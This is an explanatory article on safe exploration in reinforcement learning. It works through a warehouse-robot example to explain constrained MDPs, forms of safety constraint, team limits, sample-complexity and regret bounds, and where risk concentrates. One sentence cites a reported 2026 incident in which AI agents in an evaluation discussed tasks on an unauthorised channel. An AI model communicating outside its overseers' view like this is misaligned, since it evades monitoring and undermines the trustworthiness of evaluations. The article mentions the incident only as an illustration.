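# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning when risk is unevenly distributed across states

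## Why exploration and safety conflict

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. In some applications the errors do damage, as when a robot hits a shelf or a controller pushes the voltage on a power line out of range. Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn by trying things while keeping such damage within a limit set by its designer. The danger is usually concentrated in a few situations, and wrong actions elsewhere do little harm.

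*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) lists safe exploration as one of the practical problems of AI safety and points out that common exploration rules make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. It describes safe exploration as arguably the most studied problem on its list at the time.

### Two robots and a doorway

In a simple example, two delivery robots share a warehouse whose floor is a grid. A wall divides the floor, and the only way through is a doorway one robot wide. The state is where both robots are and what each is carrying. An action is a move to a neighbouring cell or a wait. The reward is 1 for each delivery and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a robot uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run, say a shift of 400 steps, after which the robots start again from their original places.

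The agent aims to maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of all future rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. For a robot at the doorway, standing aside for two steps therefore reduces the return by about 0.02 of the reward for a delivery. That is a very small loss for avoiding a collision, but an untrained policy reflects neither the loss nor the danger.

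Exploration means taking actions that do not currently look best, in order to learn what they lead to. Without it, a robot repeats whatever first earned a reward. Suppose all its early experience comes from its own half of the warehouse, where short deliveries earn small, steady rewards. A policy that always takes the best-looking action will never cross the doorway, so it will never collect the data that would show crossing is worth more. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) makes the general point that agents cannot learn about good behaviour they never experience.

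An operator with a complete model of the floor does not need to learn this way. *Late Autumn* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated floor based on an existing automated warehouse. The floor has 691 free cells, 470 of them in corridors one robot wide, and a single cell links its two halves. A planning program computes paths for 100 robots, and the simulator checks every move against two rules: no two robots may occupy one cell, and no two neighbours may swap places. In the two-robot warehouse, too, a "collision" means breaking either rule. Learning is used when nobody can write down beforehand how the surroundings respond to each action, which Murphy describes as the typical case. Researchers do train learning agents on simulated warehouse floors. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) used floors of 10 by 11 and 10 by 20 cells, with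 two and four robots.

### Adding a safety limit

Reward for deliveries does not separate a robot that delivers safely from one that delivers fast and crashes now and then. The designer could subtract points for each collision, but would then have to guess how many deliveries a collision is worth, and a wrong guess produces too many collisions or too few deliveries. The standard model of safe reinforcement learning, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), keeps the two apart. It adds a second signal, cost, which is positive when the agent does something unsafe, and it puts a ceiling on the total. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the model to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. With a single cost, the problem is:

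$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\,\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\,\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\le d$$

The goal is to find the policy π that makes the first bracket largest on average. 𝔼 with the subscript π denotes the average over many episodes in which the agent follows π. The average is needed because both the policy and the environment may involve chance. Σ denotes a sum over time steps t, starting at 0. At step t, the agent takes action a<sub>t</sub> in state s<sub>t</sub> and receives the reward r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), which is discounted by γ<sup>t</sup>. The second bracket is the same sum with the cost c in place of the reward r. "Subject to" restricts the choice to policies whose average discounted cost is at most d, the safety limit.

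In the warehouse, let c be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and let d be 0.1. Without discounting, the robots could then collide once in ten episodes on average. Discounting loosens this limit. With γ = 0.99, a collision halfway through a 400-step shift counts 0.13 times as much as one at the start. If collisions are spread evenly over the shift, the same d allows about four collisions in ten episodes. Any policy that meets the limit is feasible. A policy that keeps both robots on their chargers is feasible for every d, but it delivers nothing.

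The limit applies to an average, so a policy that meets it can still cause a collision on a given day. Designers who cannot accept that risk use stricter constraints, such as one that must hold at every state.

### Safe at the end, or safe on the way

The formula constrains only one policy, but training passes through thousands of policies before it stops at one, and the robots carry out all of them, with exploratory actions added. Knowing whether the final policy is feasible therefore tells us very little about how many violations happened while the robots were learning it.

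*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) built the second question into its definition of safe exploration, which asks for agents that respect safety constraints "during the initial learning period" as well as in normal operation. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposed a plain way to keep track: count the violations of each constraint separately, both during training and once the system is running. Headline results are often less demanding. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, a method for teams of agents, compare methods mainly by feasible return, which is the best return at any checkpoint whose cost is within the limit. A run that wrecked a hundred robots before it reached that checkpoint would score the same as a run that wrecked none. (They do report the worst cost along the way, as a separate figure.)

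The second question matters a great deal when the trials take place on physical robots. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that the guarantees of most exploration algorithms depend on ergodicity, the assumption that from any state, some policy leads to any other. Informally, this means that every mistake is reversible. A robot helicopter that has crashed cannot recover on its own, and Moldovan and Abbeel argued that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place. The question matters just as much in live systems that people depend on, such as drug dosing or power grid control, where exceeding a limit once can do lasting harm.

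The number of violations during training hardly matters in a faithful simulator, because a simulated collision only requires a reset. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of test tasks, noted that researchers typically train agents mostly or entirely in simulation, "where safety concerns are minimal", and predicted a shift towards real-world training because some of the real world's complexities are hard to simulate. This reassurance may not hold if the simulator leaves out relevant parts of the real system. The method in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned fast and accurate robot air hockey, but its faster motions could cause small violations because its model left out the torques and the low-level controller. If the warehouse operator trains robots in a simulator with similar gaps and lets them keep learning on the real floor,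 violations during training matter again.

### Several learners at once

When robots share an environment, the outcome of each step depends on their joint action, the combination of actions they all take. If each robot has five possible actions, two robots have 25 joint actions and ten have nearly ten million. Whether a robot can safely enter a doorway depends on what the others do at that step, so no amount of data about its actions alone is enough to determine whether entering is safe.

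Each robot also observes only part of its environment. It may see the cells around it but miss a robot behind the wall. Amato therefore defines an agent's policy as a map from its own history of observations and actions to its next action. This allows so many policies that trial and error can sample only a tiny fraction of them. For four agents with four actions and five possible observations each, Amato counts about 10<sup>23,517,968</sup> joint policies over a history of ten steps.

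The other agents also change as they learn, so the first robot has to learn in an environment that keeps changing. It may learn that the second robot waits at the doorway just as the second learns that it does better by going first. Amato notes that simple methods in which each agent learns separately may never converge because of this. Even if they do converge, the agents may fail to coordinate. Either robot can go first while the other waits, and both arrangements are equally good. But if each robot picks its part from a different arrangement, both go and collide, or both wait and neither gets through. Amato gives the general case, in which two agents have accurate but tied estimates of the value of their own actions and still choose a bad combination.

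The most common way to organise learning is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a component with access to information from every robot estimates how well the robots are doing. Once deployed, each robot acts on its own observations and any messages the design permits. Patel and Truong use two such components, one to estimate reward and one to estimate cost, and apply a team constraint, which is a single safety limit on the joint behaviour of all agents. This approach needs a training phase in which information from every robot can be gathered. Amato points out that without such a phase, for example because there is no central simulator, the agents have to learn separately while they work. Violations are then most likely to happen in the real world, and each robot has the least information with which to avoid them.

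### The conflict runs both ways

Exploration causes violations even when the underlying policy is good. Suppose the two robots have learned that the first goes through the doorway while the second waits, but each still picks one of its five actions at random 10% of the time. The second robot will then drive into the doorway in 2% of their meetings, nearly always hitting the first. If they meet fifty times a day, they will collide about once a day.

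Experiments show the effect on some tasks but not others. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) compared versions of one learning method with and without optimistic exploration, which favours actions that might turn out better than they now look. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, exploration raised the cost during training, but a version that accounted for the safety limit while exploring stayed under it. On navigation tasks with sparse obstacles, the exploration rule made almost no difference. Agents broke the limit there because costs were so rare that the learned estimate of cost was too low early in training.

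*CRAX* (2026) compared methods on eight benchmark tasks at its first level of difficulty. P3O had the highest average learning efficiency, but it also overshot the safety limit most on seven of the eight tasks. On a task with a simulated humanoid, its average overshoot was larger than the limit. Every method violated the limit noticeably on two navigation tasks, because an agent has to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

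If the designer instead makes the limit so strict from the first day that any approach to the doorway draws a heavy penalty, the robots soon learn to stay in their own halves. They stop colliding, but they also stop making deliveries across the wall. Worse, they never practise giving way, which would let them deliver across the wall safely and which they can only learn near the doorway.

Patel and Truong's results on simulated locomotion tasks roughly indicate the size of this effect. MAPPO and HAPPO do not account for cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO enforce the cost limit throughout. Co2PO allows some violations early on, and its agents warn one another when they predict danger.

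| Method | Worst cost during training | Final cost | Return in the first million steps | Best return within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 855 | 525 | 1023 | 866 |
| HAPPO | 792 | 536 | 1124 | 1023 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 1.5 | 881 | 1593 |
| MACPO | 79 | 6.9 | 622 | 738 |
| Co2PO | 231 | 12.3 | 1221 | 1709 |

Both methods that enforce the limit throughout start more slowly than the other three. But MAPPO-Lagrangian, which hardly violated the limit, ended only about 7% below Co2PO in the last column, and the owner of physical robots would probably accept that. Tolerating violations also doesn't speed up learning by itself, since MACPO incurred far more cost than MAPPO-Lagrangian and learned more slowly. Co2PO's lead may owe as much to the warnings as to the tolerance, because it also started faster than the two methods with no limit. The costs in the table come from periodic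 tests in which the agents stop choosing at random, so they would not include the daily collision at the doorway.

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* offers a cleaner comparison because its main change was a less restrictive rule for exploring near the boundary of the safe region. With this rule, agents learned faster and performed better by the end of training. Violations were higher in the first epochs but mostly lower or about the same afterwards, partly because agents that had entered the unsafe area learned how to leave it.

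Exploration and safety do not always conflict. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering out dangerous actions does not reduce eventual performance, compared with training directly under hard constraints, provided the filter is permissive enough. Approximate filters can still sharply reduce violations during training while matching or beating the usual constrained methods. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) reports a similar result for teams of agents. Its method uses a controller built around the constraints and kept violations below 2% throughout training, while the learned methods it was compared with could not guarantee safety before their networks had converged. Both approaches need a usable description of which actions are dangerous before learning starts. Such a description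 is easy to write for the doorway, but in the navigation tasks in *CRAX*, the agents had to learn which actions were dangerous by violating the limit.

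## Stating the safety limit and how much violation to allow

The warehouse operator's limit of 0.1 caps the robots' average number of collisions. The operator still has to choose which quantity to limit, whether the robots share one limit, and whether the trained policy may exceed it slightly. These choices affect how much danger can go unnoticed when the measured number looks good, and how much data the robots need.

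### What to limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common forms of constraint, of which one of the most popular is the CMDP's ceiling on expected total cost. Part of its appeal is that, if reward and cost share a discount factor, an ordinary learning algorithm can train on a single signal, reward minus λ times cost, for any weight λ. This works because the expected total of that signal equals the expected total reward minus λ times the expected total cost.

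This form is weak because it averages over starting states as well as chance events. Suppose that on 5% of shifts a badly parked pallet hides the robots from each other at the doorway, and they collide twice. On the other 95% they never collide. Without discounting, the mean cost is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The policy meets the limit exactly, yet every shift that starts with the pallet in place has two collisions. An operator who looks only at the mean cannot tell that the pallet matters.

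A joint chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong in an episode:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\bigl[\,s_t \text{ is unsafe at some step } t\,\bigr]\le \delta$$

Pr_π is the probability when the agent follows policy π, and δ is the highest probability of a violation the designer accepts. In the pallet example, the probability of a violation under the policy is 5%, so the policy passes with δ = 0.05 and fails with δ = 0.01. This form does not account for severity, since a shift with twenty collisions counts the same as a shift with one.

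The probability of entering an unsafe state is also hard to train on directly, so most methods use approximations or extra assumptions. A common substitute is to keep the expected number of unsafe steps below δ. The probability of entering an unsafe state cannot exceed that number, so it stays below δ too. This substitute can be far too strict. If an agent that enters a forbidden area usually stays there for 20 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is about 20 times the probability of entering, so the substitute limits that probability to about δ/20.

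Designers who worry most about severity can limit the average of the worst outcomes, a quantity with the name conditional value at risk (CVaR):

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C)=\min_{\nu}\Bigl\{\nu+\tfrac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}\le d$$

C is the total cost of one episode and q is the size of the tail, for example the worst 5%. The best ν is the cost that separates the worst fraction q from the rest, and the expression then equals the mean cost within that fraction. With q = 0.05 the pallet policy scores 2, twenty times the limit. With q = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean again.

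Even a tail limit can miss where the risk lies. Imagine one policy under which 10% of starting states always lead to one collision and the rest never do, and another under which every starting state carries a 10% chance of one collision. Under both, the total cost is 1 in a tenth of episodes and 0 in the others, so no constraint on the distribution of total cost can tell them apart. A state-wise constraint can, because it drops the average over starting states:

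$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\,\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Bigr]\le d\quad\text{for every state } s$$

The vertical bar means "given that the episode starts in s". The table compares the policies on each measure, again without discounting.

| Policy | Mean cost | Chance of any collision | Mean of the worst 5% | Highest expected cost from any start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of starts always lead to two collisions | 0.1 | 5% | 2 | 2 |
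| 10% of starts always lead to one collision | 0.1 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Every start has a 10% chance of one collision | 0.1 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |

The form of the limit can determine which of the two policies is acceptable. Only the pallet policy meets a 5% limit on the chance of a collision, and only the policy that spreads its risk evenly meets a state-wise limit of 0.1.

State-wise limits are harder to meet and harder to check. If a heavy robot is already moving too fast to stop, no policy can keep the expected cost below 0.1, so designers have to restrict the constraint to states from which some policy can still meet it. The agent also needs a separate cost estimate for each state, and it may have visited the dangerous ones only a few times.

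A stricter form applies to each step with certainty:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\bigl[\,c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\,\bigr]=1\quad\text{for every step } t$$

If a collision has a cost of 1 and the threshold ξ is below 1, the constraint permits no collisions. According to Wachi and colleagues, researchers use this constraint for applications such as planetary exploration and medical treatment. The threshold can change over time, like the speed limit along a road.

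A weaker constraint with a similar name limits the *expected* cost at each step, which is again an average over the states the agent might be in. If the two collisions in a pallet shift always happen at steps 50 and 90, the expected cost at each of those steps is only 0.05. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses "stepwise safety" in this weaker sense, so readers comparing guarantees need to check the formula.

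### One limit for the team, or one for each robot

With several agents, the designer can give each its own limit or set one for the team. For a single type of cost, the two kinds of constraint are:

$$\text{individual:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}c^{i}(s_t,a^{i}_t)\Bigr]\le d^{\,i}\ \text{ for every agent } i$$

$$\text{team:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Bigr]\le d$$

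The individual cost c<sup>i</sup> depends on the state and on agent i's own action a<sup>i</sup>. The team cost c depends on the joint action **a**, so it can represent events such as a collision in the doorway.

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), which introduced MACPO, gave each agent its own cost functions. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) argued that safety in a cooperative team is inherently a matter for the whole team, since one collision between two agents can make everyone fail. They implemented both individual and team limits. With individual limits, each agent estimates cost from its own observations. This task does not grow with the team, but missing information can make the estimate worse. A team limit requires one estimate based on everyone's observations and actions, which is usually more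 accurate but scales poorly to large teams.

A limit on a team's cost can also hide unequal risk among its agents. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) defines the team cost as the mean of the agents' own costs. Under that definition, ten robots meet a limit of 0.1 accidents per shift even if one robot has an accident every shift and the other nine never have one.

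Dividing the team's limit into equal shares wastes part of it when the agents face unequal risk. Suppose the cost is now the number of hits on shelves or door frames, which a robot can cause on its own, and the team limit is 0.1 hits per shift. Robot A carries goods through the doorway, with a 0.002 chance of a hit on each crossing. Robot B works on open floor and averages 0.01 hits per shift whatever it does. Under the team limit, A can use the remaining 0.09, which is enough for 45 crossings. With equal shares of 0.05, A has to stop at 25 crossings, and B has 0.04 left over that it cannot use. The team makes 44% fewer crossings and averages 0.06 hits, although the operator would have accepted 0.1. If the warehouse needs at least 30 crossings a shift, no policy can meet that requirement under equal shares.

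Shares of 0.09 and 0.01 would avoid the loss. But to set them, the operator would have to know each robot's risk before training, and often the operator can learn that only by training.

Even when the safety limit is not divided, the algorithm has to determine which robot should change its behaviour after a violation. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three warehouse robots carrying one large load past an obstacle. To clear it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing towards the goal. If all three get the same penalty when the load hits the obstacle, their corrections conflict and the robots deadlock.

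SafeDiSTL divides the cost according to how strongly each robot's action affected the violation, and it scales the shares so that their average equals the team's cost. In a transport task, its rate of safe successes was 1.6 to 5.1 times that of other constrained methods. It needs a model of the robots' motion to compute these effects. The measure also ignores direction, so a robot that pushed hard away from the obstacle could receive a large share of the cost.

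### Small violations or none

An agent that learns from samples can only estimate what a policy will cost, and the operator has to decide how to treat the error. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study two standards. Both require a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best that any policy can achieve within the limit. Relaxed feasibility lets the expected cost exceed the limit by up to ε, and strict feasibility allows no excess:

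$$\text{relaxed:}\quad V_c\le d+\varepsilon\qquad\qquad \text{strict:}\quad V_c\le d$$

V<sub>c</sub> is the expected total cost of the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. How hard the strict standard is to meet depends on the Slater constant ζ, the margin by which the safest available policy beats the limit:

$$\zeta = d-\min_{\pi}V_c^{\pi}$$

In the warehouse, leaving both robots on their chargers causes no collisions, so ζ = 0.1. If forklifts hit parked robots 0.05 times per shift on average, whatever the robots do, ζ falls to 0.05.

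Vaswani and colleagues proved that the following numbers of samples are enough, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions:

$$\text{relaxed:}\ \ \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^{3}\varepsilon^{2}}\right)\qquad\qquad \text{strict:}\ \ \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^{5}\varepsilon^{2}\zeta^{2}}\right)$$

The symbol Õ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The relaxed bound is the same as the bound for learning with no safety limit. The strict standard also has a proven matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

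The factor 1/ζ² comes from the precaution an algorithm has to take against its own errors. Its estimate of a policy's cost may be too low, so it aims for a tighter limit, d − Δ, where Δ is large enough to cover the error. Tightening the limit costs reward. One way to lower the cost by Δ is to follow the best policy most of the time and the safest policy in the remaining episodes. The best policy may use up the whole limit d, while the safest costs d − ζ, so the robots have to follow the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes. With a reward of at most 1 per step, each of those episodes can lose a return of up to 1/(1−γ). The average loss is therefore at most Δ/(ζ(1−γ)), and keeping it below ε requires

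$$\Delta\le \varepsilon\,\zeta\,(1-\gamma).$$

Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so an accuracy of Δ requires a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ². Since Δ is proportional to ζ, the number of samples is also proportional to 1/ζ². Halving ζ therefore halves the allowable error and quadruples the data required.

With γ = 0.99, ζ = 0.1 and ε = 1 (one delivery), the expected cost has to be accurate to about 0.001. For the same ε, the strict bound is a million times the relaxed one, ignoring the factors that Õ leaves out. This comparison makes the relaxed standard look better than it is, because an ε of 1 would allow an expected cost of 1.1, eleven times the limit. If the operator accepts an excess of only 0.01, a tenth of the limit, the ratio falls to about a hundred.

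When some policy has zero cost, ζ equals the limit d. Each halving of the limit then quadruples the data required, and the strict bound is infinite when the limit is zero. An operator who wants no collisions needs another kind of constraint, such as the one on each step.

The dependence on ζ remains without discounting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) found the same extra factor of 1/ζ² for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, and its lower bounds show that the factor is unavoidable.

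Extra constraints further raise the bound on how many samples the algorithm needs. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the algorithm to m constraints. Its relaxed bound grows in proportion to m and its strict bound in proportion to m³. This is another reason to be careful about splitting a team limit. If ten robots share a limit of 0.1 and can all park without using any of it, the margin is 0.1. Ten separate limits of 0.01 leave each robot a margin of 0.01. The strict bound then rises by a factor of 1,000 for the number of constraints and 100 for the smaller margin, or 100,000 in all. Because this is an upper bound, the number of samples actually needed may be much lower.

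All these results assume a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action the algorithm chooses. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues queries every state-action combination equally often, including those in which a robot drives into an occupied doorway. Two robots on a floor of 100 cells have nearly 10,000 joint positions and 25 joint actions, which makes almost 250,000 combinations before counting what they carry. On a real floor, the same procedure would cause a collision each time it sampled a dangerous combination, and the bounds cover only the number of samples, not the harm done in collecting them.

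### Regret and violations during learning

A real robot cannot jump to any state it likes. It has to get there by acting, and its early mistakes count. The usual measure of what learning costs in reward is regret, the total return that the agent gives up over T episodes compared with the best policy within the limit:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\bigl(V^{*}-V^{\pi_k}\bigr)$$

V\* is the expected return of that best policy, and V<sup>π<sub>k</sub></sup> is the expected return of the policy the agent uses in episode k. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. For example, regret that grows as √T becomes only ten times larger over a hundred times as many episodes. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average loss per episode stays the same.

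*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) showed that an agent learning by acting needs about as much data as one with a simulator. With H steps per episode, the paper's algorithm needs Õ(SAH³/ε²) episodes to meet the relaxed standard and Õ(SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)) to meet the strict one. Both match the known lower bounds.

The "zero violation" in their strict result applies to the policy the algorithm returns, which is a random mixture of all the policies it used during training, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the robots spend 50 shifts on policies with an expected cost of 0.2 and 50 on policies with an expected cost of 0. The mixture meets the limit because its expected cost is exactly 0.1. If we count only the excess over the limit, the same 100 shifts contain 50 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 5 units of violation. Stradi, Marchesi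 and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, object to this offsetting because avoiding one crash does not undo an earlier one.

The stricter measure, strong violation, adds up only the positive excesses. Strong regret likewise adds up only the positive shortfalls in reward. Under the ordinary definition, an unsafe episode can lower the agent's regret, because an unsafe policy can collect more reward than the best safe one.

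*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) explains what a bound on strong violation means in practice. If total strong violation grows no faster than √T, a million episodes contain at most about 10,000 that exceed the limit by 0.1 or more, ignoring constants and logarithms. A bound that lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones does not guarantee this.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) goes further with FlexDOME, a method that keeps strong violation almost constant however long training lasts. FlexDOME starts with a limit stricter than the real one and loosens it as its estimates improve. This caution reduces reward. Strong regret grows as T<sup>5/6</sup>, which is about 100,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for a method whose regret grows as √T. In return, the policies converge near the best one,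 so the operator can use the latest policy instead of a mixture of old ones.

### Safe from the first episode

Even if total violation barely grows over time, some collisions can still occur, probably early on. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026), which studies problems with a single state, points out that the first rounds are the most critical because the agent has no information for choosing a safe strategy.

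With no further assumptions, an agent cannot combine safety in every episode with sublinear regret. Stradi and colleagues credit this result to Bernasconi and colleagues (2022), who established it even for single-state problems. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) gives a proof for a general case. Suppose an agent knows that a set of actions is safe, and that for every action outside the set, some possible world agrees with everything the agent could observe inside the set but makes that outside action unsafe. The agent can then never justify leaving the set, however much data it collects there. If the best action inside the set is worse than the best safe action overall by an amount c\*, the agent loses at least c\* in every round, so its regret over T rounds is at least c\* × T.

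If the charger is the only place known to be safe, a warehouse robot can stay there for a thousand shifts without learning anything about the doorway. It needs either an assumption that connects its observations to places it hasn't observed, or a safe policy that takes it to new places.

Theorists often assume that the agent starts with a strictly safe policy, one that stays below the safety limit by some margin. Stradi and colleagues note that real applications often have a "do-nothing" policy of this kind. For self-driving cars, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller that keeps to strict speed limits. Even a policy that keeps a robot on its charger works, because the agent can alternate between the safe policy and an untested one, and the safe policy's margin offsets the risk of the untested one.

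The table shows how the guarantees improve when the agent knows more at the start. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on problem size, and assumes ζ is at most 1. The last column counts only amounts above the safety limit, without offsetting them by amounts below it.

| What the agent knows or assumes | Result | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some policy meets the limit | Stradi and colleagues | sublinear | sublinear |
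| Some policy beats the limit, but the agent does not know which | Zuo and colleagues | T<sup>5/6</sup> | near-constant |
| Some policy beats the limit, but the agent does not know which | Stradi and colleagues | √T/ζ² + 1/ζ⁴ | 1/ζ⁴ |
| A particular policy beats the limit by ζ<sub>0</sub> | Zuo and Stradi | √T/ζ + 1/(ζ<sub>0</sub>ζ) | none, with high probability |

The entry 1/ζ⁴ is constant in the sense that it does not grow with T, but for ζ = 0.1 it is already 10,000.

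*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) gives the bound in the last row and proves that no always-safe algorithm can have a substantially better one. The paper distinguishes the margin ζ<sub>0</sub> of the policy the agent already knows from the largest margin available, ζ. A starting policy with a small margin need not slow learning permanently, because the agent can first search safely for a policy with a margin of at least ζ/2. The search takes a number of episodes that grows as 1/(ζ<sub>0</sub>ζ). With ζ<sub>0</sub> = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, the bound for a million episodes is about 11,000. The best bound for an algorithm that keeps relying on the first policy is √T/ζ<sub>0</sub>, or 100,000. As with a simulator, the number of episodes needed to bring the average regret down to a given level is proportional to 1/ζ², so halving ζ quadruples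 it.

Knowing a safe policy matters more than knowing exactly how safe it is. Li and colleagues showed that an agent that knows a safe policy can estimate that policy's costs cautiously while it learns and still keep every policy it uses within the limit. If the agent does not know a safe policy, their method incurs a constant total violation while it looks for one.

In these results, "safe in every episode" still refers to an average. Suppose the known policy causes no collisions, the limit is an expected 0.1 collisions per shift, and an untested policy might cause as many as one per shift. Before each shift, the algorithm that Zuo and Stradi build on would choose between the policies at random, with a 10% chance of running the untested one. Before that choice, the expected number of collisions is at most 0.1, so the shift counts as safe. But in shifts when the untested policy runs, the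 expected number could be as high as one.

When a safety constraint applies to each step, the agent must learn which actions are safe in which states. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, 2026) analyses an algorithm that does this by eliminating actions it had wrongly considered safe. One bound on its total violation grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. A second bound, which depends on a gap specific to the problem, grows far more slowly, as a power of the logarithm of that number.

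## Finding the states where risk is concentrated

An agent that knows which states are dangerous can explore freely in the warehouse's open aisles and be cautious only at the doorway.

### Why danger gathers in a few places

A single wrong step does harm only from states that border a hazard. On a square island of 100 by 100 cells, for example, 396 of the 10,000 cells, about 4%, touch the water. From any other cell, the agent can make any single move without entering the water.

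The dangerous area around an obstacle grows with speed. A robot that moves at speed v and brakes at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If b is 0.5 metres per second squared, that is 1 metre at a speed of 1 metre per second and 4 metres at a speed of 2. With a shelf 3 metres ahead, the slow robot can stop in time, but the fast one will crash whatever it does. Cars follow nearly the same rule. According to The AA's *Stopping Distances*, a British guide for motorists, a car needs about 3 car lengths to stop from 20 mph and about 24 from 70 mph, which is eight times the distance at three and a half times the speed. The dangerous states are therefore combinations of position and speed, and can't be identified from position alone.

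*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a braking car to explain dead ends, which are states from which every policy leads to a violation. The last chance to avoid the crash comes just before the car enters a dead end, which can be long before the crash itself.

With several agents, risk is also concentrated where their paths meet, such as the doorway or narrow corridor that *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) uses as a test. Excessive caution also causes problems there. According to *FASTFUNNELS* (2026), many multi-robot systems slow down in narrow spaces because the robots deadlock while trying to stay safe.

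Road deaths are also concentrated. Drivers spend only a small part of most journeys at intersections, yet 12,036 of the 42,514 people who died in US traffic in 2022 died in crashes involving an intersection or driveway, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *About Intersection Safety*. Misbehaviour by software agents can be concentrated too. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in a July 2026 incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised channel were among the 198 of 898 that no model had solved. The incident happened in an evaluation, so it illustrates concentration but does not test the methods described here.

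### Risk in the state and risk in the policy

A collision at the doorway may be the fault of the situation or of the robot's driving. Two quantities separate these:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s)=\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\bigl[\text{a violation follows}\mid s_0=s\bigr]\qquad\qquad \rho^{*}(s)=\min_{\pi}\rho^{\pi}(s)$$

The first, ρ<sup>π</sup>(s), is the probability of a violation if the agent starts in state s and follows policy π. The second, ρ\*(s), is the same probability under the safest possible policy. It measures the risk inherent in the state, which no policy can reduce, and it equals 1 at a dead end.

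Suppose a robot stands in front of the doorway while another comes through. If the waiting robot picks one of its five actions at random, it has a 20% chance of driving into the doorway at the next step. The trained robot that acts at random 10% of the time has a 2% chance. The state's own risk is zero, since the robot can wait. For the fast robot 3 metres from the shelf, all three figures are 100%.

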